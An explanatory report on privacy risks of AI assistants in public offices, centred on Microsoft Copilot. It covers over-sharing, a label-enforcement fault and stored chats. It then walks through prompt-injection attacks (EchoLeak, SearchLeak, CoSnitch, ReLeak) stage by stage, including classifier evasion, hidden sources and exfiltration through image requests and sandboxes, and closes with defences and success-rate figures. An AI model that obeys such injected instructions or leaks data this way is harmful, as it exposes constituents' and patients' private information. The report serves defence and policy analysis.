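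A manager in England's National Health Service (NHS), who had no product to sell, has described something similar. Flashman's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* includes the manager's anonymous account of opening Copilot for the first time and finding personnel folders, letters to patients about errors in their care, and files with sensitive patient information. The manager panicked and closed it. Flashman, who works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, replied that Copilot should not have changed anyone's access rights and that the manager might have had good reason to see many of these files. The account suggests that staff may not know what they can open until an assistant shows them, though it doesn't prove that the permissions were wrong.

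NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* warns of the same problem on a larger scale. Many NHS organisations share one Microsoft environment, so a file that one organisation sets to "public" may appear in the results of staff at another. The same could happen in a legislature whose members' offices shared an environment, and the files might then reach an opposing party's office.

Neither Fortune nor Microsoft's guidance gives a measured rate of over-shared files. An organisation could measure its own with a Microsoft tool that checks its 100 busiest SharePoint sites every week for sensitive files and overly broad sharing. Microsoft has a reason to publicise the problem because it sells tools to address it, although some come with a Copilot licence. It also has a reason to play the problem down, since alarmed customers might not buy Copilot.

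An office can respond by hiding a site from Copilot or by correcting the permissions. Hiding is quick, but anyone with access can still open the files, and Copilot can't use them even for people who need them for their jobs. Microsoft recommends hiding sites only as a short-term measure. Correcting permissions takes much longer because somebody has to decide who needs each site, but it also stops people who don't need the files from opening them directly.

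### The Copilot label fault

Organisations can also put a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", on an email or document and write a data loss prevention rule that excludes everything with that label from Copilot. The label alone is not always enough. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, labelled content that Copilot skips in some Office programs is still available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat.

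On 21 January 2026, customers reported that the rule had failed and Copilot was summarising labelled emails. Microsoft acknowledged the fault on 3 February in service notice CW1226324. The company blamed a "code issue" and was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The fault was in the "work" tab of Copilot Chat, which searches a user's own mail and files, so it should not have affected the plain chatbot that the Senate uses.

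The error affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but a reply usually quotes the message it answers. Copilot could potentially reach entire threads in those folders, including incoming emails, according to Turner, in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. A caseworker's Sent Items folder could contain most of the letters the caseworker has answered.

It is also unclear how long the fault had existed before customers noticed it. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the error had always been there or was introduced by a later change, and called on Microsoft to publish an incident report. The site then tested the repaired version by labelling an email about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot acknowledged that an internal reference existed but did not reveal its contents.

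Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that any drafts or sent emails Copilot processed would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*.

The fault mattered to the NHS because its safeguards relied on labels. Under the *Copilot technical readiness guide*, an organisation on the shared NHS system must adopt the common label policy before it can add Copilot licences. The *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same month as Microsoft's notice, tells staff that Copilot can read everything they can, except documents labelled "Official Sensitive". This exception covers documents and the fault affected emails,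 so the policy may still have been accurate, but staff who read it would probably have expected labelled emails to be safe too.

Despite the fault, NHS England decided in June to give Copilot to 505,000 staff, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff*. The European Parliament was more cautious. In February its IT department reportedly blocked the AI features built into staff devices, out of concern that they could upload confidential correspondence to the cloud.

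### Two meanings of "leak"

Whether the Copilot fault was a leak depends on how "leak" is defined. In the narrow sense, information leaks when it reaches someone not authorised to have it. A broader definition also includes someone using information in a way that breaks the conditions set for it, even if nobody new sees it.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because the summaries went to the owner of the mailbox. By the narrow definition, there was no leak. But Microsoft also said that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content and had not done so, which is a leak by the broad definition. The company's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the policies were still in place but Copilot was not following them. *Microsoft 365 Copilot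 Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) more accurately describes this as a failure of policy enforcement.

There is a good case for the narrow definition. Constituents suffer when somebody learns something about them, and nobody learns anything new from a summary that only their own caseworker reads. An agency that reported every such summary as a breach would make it harder to notice cases like the one in New South Wales, where the file reached a company with no right to it.

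Offices often set conditions on information to prevent later disclosure. Suppose a caseworker asks Copilot for a briefing on local housing problems. Copilot includes a sentence about one family from a labelled email, and the caseworker, who doesn't recognise it, sends the briefing to another office. The family's details have now reached someone who shouldn't have them, and the mail log shows only that the caseworker sent a document.

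The narrow definition also depends on what "authorised" means. Adele's permissions let her read about Project Thunderbolt, so the software treated her as authorised, but Microsoft's presenter says she should not have had access. If a vendor reports that nobody gained unauthorised access, a constituent learns that the software applied the permissions, but not whether they were right.

The broad definition is also awkward, because the same act can be a leak in one organisation and routine work in another. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* warns staff that entering patient information into Copilot Chat is a data breach, which they must record as an incident. The national NHS policy allows Copilot for administrative work with sensitive information, but local rules take precedence. An office could deal with this by recording, for each incident, both who received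 the information and which condition was broken. For the Copilot fault, it would fill in only the second.

### Conversations that stay behind

Copilot's stored prompts and responses can outlast the letters they summarise. NHS England says people keep their usual legal rights over personal data when an organisation uses Copilot. A patient who asks for a copy of their records might therefore be entitled to summaries that staff generated and forgot. An office would miss these summaries if it searched only its letters and case files.

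When staff use a personal account, the office doesn't control the stored copy of what they submit. OpenAI's staff and contractors can open stored conversations for safety reviews and technical work, according to Times News Group. It also cites reports of stolen ChatGPT passwords for sale on criminal forums. If the spreadsheet was still in the New South Wales contractor's account history, anyone who bought the contractor's password could have read it without accessing a government system.

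Conversations can also leak through shared links. Some chatbots let a user turn a conversation into a web page, and depending on the settings, anyone with the address may be able to read it without logging in. A caseworker might send a link to a colleague, who forwards it to an outside adviser, and the page stays up until someone removes it. An office with a business account can often limit such links to people in the organisation.

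Lawyers, courts and investigators can also demand the logs. Grassley asked for every document that Gottumukkala had uploaded, along with emails, drafts, calendar entries and other records about the use of ChatGPT. If investigators similarly demanded a caseworker's conversations, they could receive details about hundreds of constituents unrelated to the investigation, unless someone removed those details first.

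Keeping logs for a shorter time would reduce what all of these people could obtain, but it would also make it harder for an office to find out whose details an assistant had disclosed. The NSW Reconstruction Authority took about seven months after the upload to reach a reliable count, even though it eventually had the whole file to work from.

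## How a stranger's message can make an assistant leak data

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant, as when a member of the public gets an agency's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in an email, document or web page that the assistant reads on someone else's behalf. A stranger could email instructions to a legislator's office and, when a caseworker's assistant retrieves the message, receive information from files that only the caseworker can open. The stranger would need neither a password nor direct access to the assistant.

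Both kinds of prompt injection predate the assistants that governments now use. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, credit Perez and Ribeiro with identifying in 2022 that attackers could use prompt injection to make a model carry out their own task or reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect kind, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

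### No firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model works out a probability for the next token from all the tokens before it:

$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n)$$

For a caseworker's assistant, the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the system prompt, the caseworker's request and the retrieved letters, one after another. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether the writer was allowed to give instructions.

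Developers put special marker tokens between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a retrieved document. This training makes the model more likely to follow that priority but doesn't guarantee it, and unfamiliar wording can get around it. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that models "are incapable of considering the source of the tokens", which is slightly too strong for a model trained on such markers. The problem is still real, because the same calculation processes a letter and determines what the assistant does next.

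Casework makes malicious instructions harder to filter out, because honest letters are full of instructions too. Constituents ask the office to ring the benefits agency, send copies of a file, or keep a claim secret from a relative. A useful assistant has to list these requests for the caseworker and perhaps draft replies. A filter that blocked every letter containing an instruction would block much of the office's mail.

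### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, takes in text that a stranger controls, and can send information out. Willison (2025), a software developer, set out these conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* five days after the EchoLeak flaw became public. His rule is useful to people who aren't developers because an office can check it without knowing anything about the model.

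An assistant connected to a casework mailbox can access private data and is meant to read messages from strangers. A law firm could limit its assistant to messages from clients and colleagues, but a legislator's office is supposed to hear from people it has never met. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Nearly all constituent mail comes from outside, so an office that used such an option would lose much of the benefit of using an assistant for casework.

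The stranger's text can also be in an attachment. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then gets a live connection to the user's conversation and can send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Caseworkers routinely open documents from strangers, including doctors' letters, tax forms and photographs of damaged houses.

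Of the conditions for a leak, an office is most likely to overlook the need for a way to send the data out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the Copilot of early 2025 could not send email on its own. But displaying a picture from a website can also send data out, because the browser has to request the picture by its web address, and that address can contain other text, which the website's owner can then read.

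The Senate's plain chatbot is less exposed because the only private data it has is what the user gives it. But if an aide pastes in a stranger's letter along with notes on other cases, the stranger's text and the private data are in the same context window. The data is then protected only by whatever stops the chatbot from sending information out.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot and is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the team got past Microsoft's safeguards one after another.

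The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it from reaching the model. The team got past it by writing the instructions as if for the employee who received the email, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of good training examples, since injections can be on any subject and in any style or language. More examples would probably help only up to a point, because normal work emails also contain instructions to employees.

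Copilot then had to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. Searches of this kind often split a long message into pieces and give each piece its own vector, so one email can match many questions. The team wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to common workplace topics, and repeated the instructions in each. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in the team's test Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. No safeguard separated outside mail from internal files at this stage.

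The assistant may also retrieve the email days after it arrives. If it did so for 2% of a caseworker's questions, and the caseworker asked 20 questions a day, the chance of at least one retrieval in a five-day week would be $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. (The 2% is invented, and real questions are not independent.) An attacker who wrote to a congressional office could also easily guess the topics, since most casework concerns a few agencies. Staff who remove malicious messages after delivery, as the House's do, reduce the time in which the email can be retrieved, but they first have to recognise an email that the classifier missed.

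Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the email's instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context window. The permission system worked correctly, since Copilot opened nothing the user couldn't open. But permissions depend on whose account is making the request, and Copilot was following the attacker's instructions through the user's account. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges borrowing those of a more powerful one. Willison sees no need for a new term, because the same pattern had already appeared in about a dozen products.

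EchoLeak could have exposed anything in Copilot's context window, which held the conversation so far, any mail and files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. The data an attacker could have stolen therefore depended on what the user asked about. A caseworker who asked which veterans' claims were overdue would have put several constituents' details at risk, while one who asked about the office's holiday policy would have exposed much less.

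The model then wrote the information into a web address in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites before the user saw them, but the filter missed the attacker's link because it was written in a less common notation that produces the same result as the usual one. At this point the attack still needed the user to click the link.

The browser requests pictures automatically, so using a picture instead of a link removed the need for a click. The link filter had the same gap for pictures. Microsoft also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material on Copilot's page. The list included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's site. The team first tried SharePoint, but the user would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any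 address. The browser requested the picture through this service, which passed the request, with the stolen information in it, to the attacker's server.

Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, which might have led the user to the strange email. In the email, the attacker asked the recipient not to refer to it for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the list. Reddy and Gujral write that the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or picture.

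Ravia states that the attack did not depend on specific user behaviour, and it's true that the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the user did have to ask Copilot something, so an employee who had a licence but never used Copilot was safe from this attack.

Only some of these failures were specific to AI. The gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web-security mistakes, which Microsoft could fix without changing the model. They mattered because the model would write a stranger's web address, with private information inside it, into an answer for its user. Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May 2025, and the flaw, EchoLeak, became public on 11 June. The House's technical staff only began testing Copilot that June, after the fix, but later flaws existed while the House was using Copilot more widely.

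### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, needed one click from the user. The attack used a link to Copilot's search page with a request already written into the address (Taler, 2026). When the user clicked the link, Copilot carried out the request. Tools that look for suspicious links did not block it because it led to a genuine Microsoft site.

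SearchLeak put the attacker's words where the user's own request belongs. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user from the author of a retrieved letter would have followed them, so SearchLeak doesn't fit neatly into either the direct or the indirect kind of attack. It also gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak did. The link could make Copilot search for something specific, such as a recent email with a login code in its title, so the attacker didn't have to wait for the user to ask about something valuable.

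Two more safeguards then failed. Copilot turned any web code in its answers into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture by then. The list of approved sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can fetch a picture from any address to analyse it. Bing therefore delivered the stolen text, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

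Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft repaired its servers in early June, before Varonis disclosed the flaw on 15 June. Microsoft rated it critical, but the published scores differ. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's record, gives 6.5 out of 10 and assumes the attack requires user action. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives 7.5 and assumes it doesn't. The lower score fits Taler's description better, since the attack needed a click.

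Varonis found CoSnitch in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, by asking Copilot why it had refused requests and using its explanations to get around the refusals. CoSnitch again used a link that ran the attacker's request. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attacker could get the user's conversations with Copilot and the contents of any connected accounts, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. Varonis also found that a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions stayed there after the user changed passwords.

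Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in a Copilot product for individuals, although it says the attack takes data "from enterprises". An office with the business version of Copilot was not directly exposed, but an aide who had connected a personal account to a mailbox containing constituents' letters could have been, and the office would have had no way to check. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026.

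The newest attacks reuse EchoLeak's approach. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three of them on 3 December. The same team found EchoLeak, and is now called Cato AI Labs because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks begin with an email that the user never opens and that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how the attacks differ in the way the information gets out.

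One attack used a picture and Bing, as SearchLeak had, but required no click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, well after the June repair, so that repair had apparently not stopped data from leaking through Bing. Another attack made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the stolen information in a link. Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker's address when they automatically processed the new file.

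The last attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The interpreter is supposed to be a sandbox, an environment closed off from the network. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the attacks, notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers still got data out of it. Custom agents built with Microsoft's tools can use the same interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that those agents had the flaw.

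| Attack | Entry | Data within reach | Way out | Fixed | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieves | Contents of the context window | A picture request relayed by Teams | May 2025 | None; Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected |
| SearchLeak | One click on a link to a Microsoft site | The user's mail, calendar and files | A picture request relayed by Bing | Early June 2026 | None; listed as "Not Exploited" |
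| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | One click on a link | Conversations and connected accounts | A request to the attacker's server | Mid-August 2026 | Varonis found none |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | An email that Copilot retrieves | Whatever the user can open | A program that contacts the attacker directly | 17 September 2026 | Cato knew of none |
| ReLeak, generated files | An email that Copilot retrieves | Whatever the user can open | A link in a saved file, followed by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 | Cato knew of none |
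| ReLeak, pictures | An email that Copilot retrieves | Whatever the user can open | A picture request relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 | Cato knew of none |

Five of the six attacks used a feature of a Microsoft product that was reasonable in itself, such as showing pictures, previewing links or running code. Each feature could leak data once a stranger could influence what the model wrote. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells products that defend against such attacks. But Bing could be used to leak data again within weeks of a repair, which reflects badly on Microsoft.

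House staff were using Copilot in August 2026, when all three ReLeak flaws were still unpatched. Whether an attacker could have exploited these flaws against the House depends on which features it had switched on, and the House has not published that.

### What the office would see

In EchoLeak, the user's own browser requested the picture. An office that recorded its network traffic would have logged the request, but only as a computer contacting Microsoft Teams, which is routine traffic in an office that uses Teams. The attacker's address was inside the request, where encryption normally hides it from anyone monitoring the network.

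The ReLeak attack that used generated files sent information out without passing it through the office's network, so a firewall there could not have blocked or recorded the transfer. In Cato's tests, according to Antipov, Microsoft's servers sent the information between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

Some traces should remain elsewhere. The malicious email is still in the mailbox unless someone deletes it, the generated file is in the user's storage, and Microsoft keeps a copy of Copilot's prompts and responses. An investigator could search those responses for outside web addresses, but would need a reason to start, and a caseworker who got a sensible answer with a broken picture in it would be unlikely to report a theft. Only Microsoft can see the requests that leave its servers, so the office would depend on the company to notice them,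 record them and tell its customers.

For SearchLeak, Taler recommends watching for links to Copilot's search page that contain long, encoded requests. This is practical for an organisation with a security team, but a small state agency may have nobody to do it. It also would not catch an attack that arrived as plain text in an email.

### Questioning a public chatbot

With an agency's public chatbot, the attacker is the user. They don't need to get a message to a member of staff or use a picture to send the data out, because the chatbot answers them directly. The only one of Willison's conditions left to worry about is access to private data.

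A chatbot that answers from the agency's published web pages can leak little beyond its system prompt. The risk is much higher if the chatbot can look up claims and the model decides whose claim to look up. Someone could pose as a claimant's daughter, or as a member of the agency's staff, and keep trying different stories until one worked. If ordinary software checks the person's login first and passes only that person's record to the model, no story can make the chatbot leak other people's records, because they never enter the context window.

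Criminals appear to have used this approach against a company. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts. The evidence is thin, because it is one sentence in a report about something else, and it does not specify whether the attackers used prompt injection or the kind of lie that also works on human support staff. No similar case at a government agency seems to be public.

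### Demonstrations and real thefts

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft through EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. On Matsuoka's scale of evidence, they are weaknesses in real products, not incidents. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the "First Real-World" exploit of its kind, which could mislead readers. The product and its defences were real, but researchers carried out the attack, and the paper reports no sign that anyone else did.

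The demonstrations are strong evidence that the attack is possible. Microsoft accepted the reports, gave the flaws numbers in the public catalogue and changed its servers, which it would be unlikely to do if the flaws weren't real. Besides Cato and Varonis, Lahav's team at the security company Rubrik broke into Copilot conversations through a document. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another set of flaws, since repaired, in both the business and consumer versions, one of which let instructions persist in Copilot's memory. Success by four teams in two years is harder to attribute to luck or unusual skill than success by one, and it suggests that the product had many such flaws and that some probably remain.

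Finding the flaws may also be getting easier, because attackers can use AI agents to help. Antipov reports that Cato used agents, under human direction, to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a working office. Researchers need it to work only once, on an account they control, with secrets they planted and a question they chose. A real attacker has to guess what a caseworker will ask, get past the mail gateway, and hope that something worth stealing is in the context window at the same moment. But the attacker can send many emails to many offices and needs only a few to work.

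The lack of known victims is more reassuring for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked, but once Microsoft knew how the attack worked, it could in principle search its own records for requests of that kind, so its statement is some evidence. For ReLeak, Cato said only that it knew of no affected customers. Cato cannot see inside the accounts of Microsoft's customers, so it would be unlikely to know of a victim unless the victim noticed the attack and reported it, and victims of these attacks are unusually unlikely to notice.

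The attackers with the best reason to use such a flaw would also keep quiet about it. An intelligence service can keep reading a legislator's immigration casework without having to act on it, whereas a criminal who steals bank details has to use them eventually, and the bank may then trace the fraud.

The record also extends beyond these four cases. Matsuoka's review of the evidence up to 5 August 2026 lists "confused deputies", programs tricked into using their authority for someone who lacks it, among the failures that have happened outside the laboratory. EchoLeak would have been an example if a criminal had used it, but the category is much broader than stealing data by email, so its inclusion doesn't establish that anyone has stolen data that way.

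An office can therefore reasonably believe that a stranger's email could have extracted constituent information from Copilot at several points in 2025 and 2026, and that there is no public evidence that one did. Stolen passwords and careless uploads have many more known victims. Microsoft could reduce the uncertainty by publishing, for each flaw it repaired, how far back it searched its records, which requests it looked for and how many it found. Finding no suspicious requests in a year of complete server records would be much stronger evidence that the flaws were not exploited than a statement that nobody has complained.

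## Whether prompt injection can be prevented

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws by closing the routes that let data out. The underlying weakness remains, because nobody can guarantee that a current model won't follow instructions in a stranger's email. Even if a model does follow them, an office can do a lot to keep constituent information from getting out, and some of these measures work however the model behaves.

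### The argument that the flaw is inherent

Pessimists argue that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, because a model reads instructions and data in one stream of text, and neither training nor filtering separates the two with certainty. Attackers can keep trying, so some attempts will succeed.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns programmers against assuming that the two problems have similar solutions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, but a language model doesn't separate them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", which outsiders may always be able to trick, and advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging instead of waiting for a fix.

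The models that offices use today process instructions and data as a single stream, but this limitation applies only to the model, not to the software around it. The mail system records which messages came from outside, and ordinary software can use that information before the model runs and after it answers.

No training method or filter is certain to stop prompt injection, but that doesn't show that the success rate of attacks must stay above some minimum. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection in the way that programmers fixed SQL injection.

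Attackers can certainly keep trying, since email costs almost nothing to send. Whether they must eventually succeed depends on how their chances change. If attempt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

If every message has the same nonzero chance $p_i$ of succeeding, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding approaches 100% as the number of messages $n$ grows. This doesn't happen if the probabilities fall fast enough. Suppose each message has a 0.1% chance at first, and developers halve that chance after every 100 messages. The probabilities then add up to at most $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots=0.2$, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding stays below 20%. Nobody has shown that real success rates fall this steadily, and they can rise again when a vendor changes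 the model or adds a connector.

The argument gives good reason to expect that some hostile messages will steer some assistants. It doesn't establish that data will be stolen, because theft also requires the assistant to have access to private data and a way to send it out.

The history of SQL injection suggests that a complete fix isn't enough to prevent harm. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because few database-backed websites had protected themselves. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

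### Defences from the model outwards

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built to find weaknesses in its models before release. OpenAI trains its newer models against GPT-Red's attacks while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate work. An office benefits from this kind of training without doing anything, but the Center for Internet Security warns in its report, as summarised by Help Net Security, that studies have found training insufficient on its own.

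Software can also put tags around outside text to tell the model that the text is data. Reddy and Gujral propose this for Copilot under the heading "strict partitioning", and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made injection harder. The partitioning isn't strict, however, because the model may still obey the tagged text.

Screening tries to catch hostile text before the model reads it. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest form, since an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid them. A trained classifier does better, but EchoLeak got past Microsoft's. Research in 2025 found that most of the published defences it tested failed once attackers adapted to them. AI4I (2026) reports a similar pattern for jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Fixed tricks almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for nearly all the successes.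 A vendor's statement that its filter blocked 99% of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will block new ones.

Restrictions on output can be much firmer, because ordinary software enforces them. If an assistant's page never loads pictures from outside, no wording in an email can make it load one, and the restriction would hardly affect a caseworker's work. But it is difficult to find every route through which data could leak. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content after EchoLeak, but the ReLeak attacks later used other routes. Lists of approved destinations can also leave routes open. In a demonstration that Help Net Security describes, a coding assistant read hidden instructions on a web page and sent program code and an access key to an outside service that the tool's default settings approved.

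Limiting an assistant's privileges reduces the loss when everything else fails. If an assistant can open only one constituent's file at a time, an attack can leak that file but not the hundreds of others in the casework folder. The Senate's ban on connected tools goes further. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger can't search a caseworker's mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied literally, this rule would stop Copilot from combining a new email with the office's own records, which is much of its purpose.

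Human approval works best for actions that a person can see and understand, such as sending a message. It would have limited Morris II, a demonstration in which an email assistant read a malicious message and then wrote new emails containing that message and private information. A caseworker reading the drafts could have noticed either one. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the browser sent the data out when it displayed the answer, before there was anything to approve.

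Protection also depends on whether software or the model decides when to ask for the user's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a policy that tells the model when to stop and get that consent. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in workplace software, so they measured the model's own mistakes more than its resistance to attackers. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Astra made far fewer harmful mistakes to begin with, which left less for the policy to improve, but these results suggest that telling a model to ask first adds little protection against leaks. A mail program that blocks every message until someone presses a button doesn't depend on the model to ask.

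The last measure is monitoring. David C suggests recording the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, and investigating failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack working. That would catch someone experimenting on the office's own assistant, but not someone who practised elsewhere and sent the office only the finished message. Full records would also give the office more copies of constituents' letters to protect.

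### A design that isolates the stranger's text

Some designs let the model read a hostile email but prevent the email from controlling what the assistant does. One is CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich. David C describes their work as one of the first major publications on this approach. Some of the same researchers then contributed to a paper setting out different architectures for different uses.

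A simplified design of this kind could work as follows. Suppose Maria Keller, the imaginary constituent with the disability claim, emails to ask why her payment is late. A caseworker selects her email and asks the assistant to draft a reply.

1. A planning model receives the caseworker's request and a list of available tools, but not Keller's email. It writes a short program: get the selected email, find the sender's case file, identify the question, write an answer, and save it as a draft addressed to the sender.
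2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as outside text, and the label stays attached to anything derived from it.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the email. It has to choose the type of question from a fixed list, such as "late payment" or "missing document". The software rejects any other output.
4. The software finds Keller's case file using the address recorded by the mail system and checks that this address belongs to a verified constituent. Nothing written in the email can change which file it opens.
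5. A writing model, also without tools, receives the email and Keller's file and drafts a reply.
6. The software checks the draft's labels against the office's rules. Information from Keller's file may go only to Keller and the staff on her case, so the software would refuse to save the draft to any other address. It also removes links and pictures.
7. The caseworker reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

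Now suppose the email contains hidden instructions to collect other constituents' letters and send them elsewhere. The planning model never receives these instructions. The reading model might follow them, but it can only choose the wrong item from the list. The writing model might follow them too, but it has no access to other letters and no way to send them. The attack fails even if both models follow the instructions.

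The protection depends on the software being correct. If a programmer forgot that a saved draft can trigger a link preview, data could leave that way, much as it did in ReLeak. The labels are also better at preventing leaks than errors. A hostile email could still make the writing model state a false deadline or promise something the office can't do, and the caseworker would have to catch the mistake. If someone has taken over Keller's email account, the system will send her information to the thief, as a human caseworker might.

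The main drawback is that some tasks can't be planned before reading the letter. Keller might forward a four-page notice from the benefits agency and ask the office to do whatever the notice says. The planning model can't write the steps without knowing what the notice requires. The assistant could ask the caseworker to choose the next step, which is safe but slower, or it could let the notice shape the plan, which brings back the vulnerability to prompt injection. The design would therefore make the assistant much less useful for open-ended requests but would hardly affect sorting mail into categories.

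An office would also have to write the rules for who may receive what, and casework has many exceptions. Keller's sister, for example, may be allowed to receive some documents but not others. Rules that are too strict would block legitimate replies, and staff might go back to pasting letters into an ordinary chatbot. Before buying such a system, an office could give it and an ordinary assistant the same few hundred routine tasks, count how many each completed, then repeat the test with hostile text in the letters.

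### Measured success rates

The published figures for 2026 show large improvements, but they vary greatly with the model, the test and the number of attempts.

OpenAI's main test uses GPT-Red to attack its models through outside content such as emails, web pages and files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in August, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks typed by a user. In September, the indirect rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a much weaker result for GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation, which failed 2.87% of the time.

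Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an external test of Astra with OpenAI. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026 and measured how often at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports older figures, from February, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which show how much the setting matters.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
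|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
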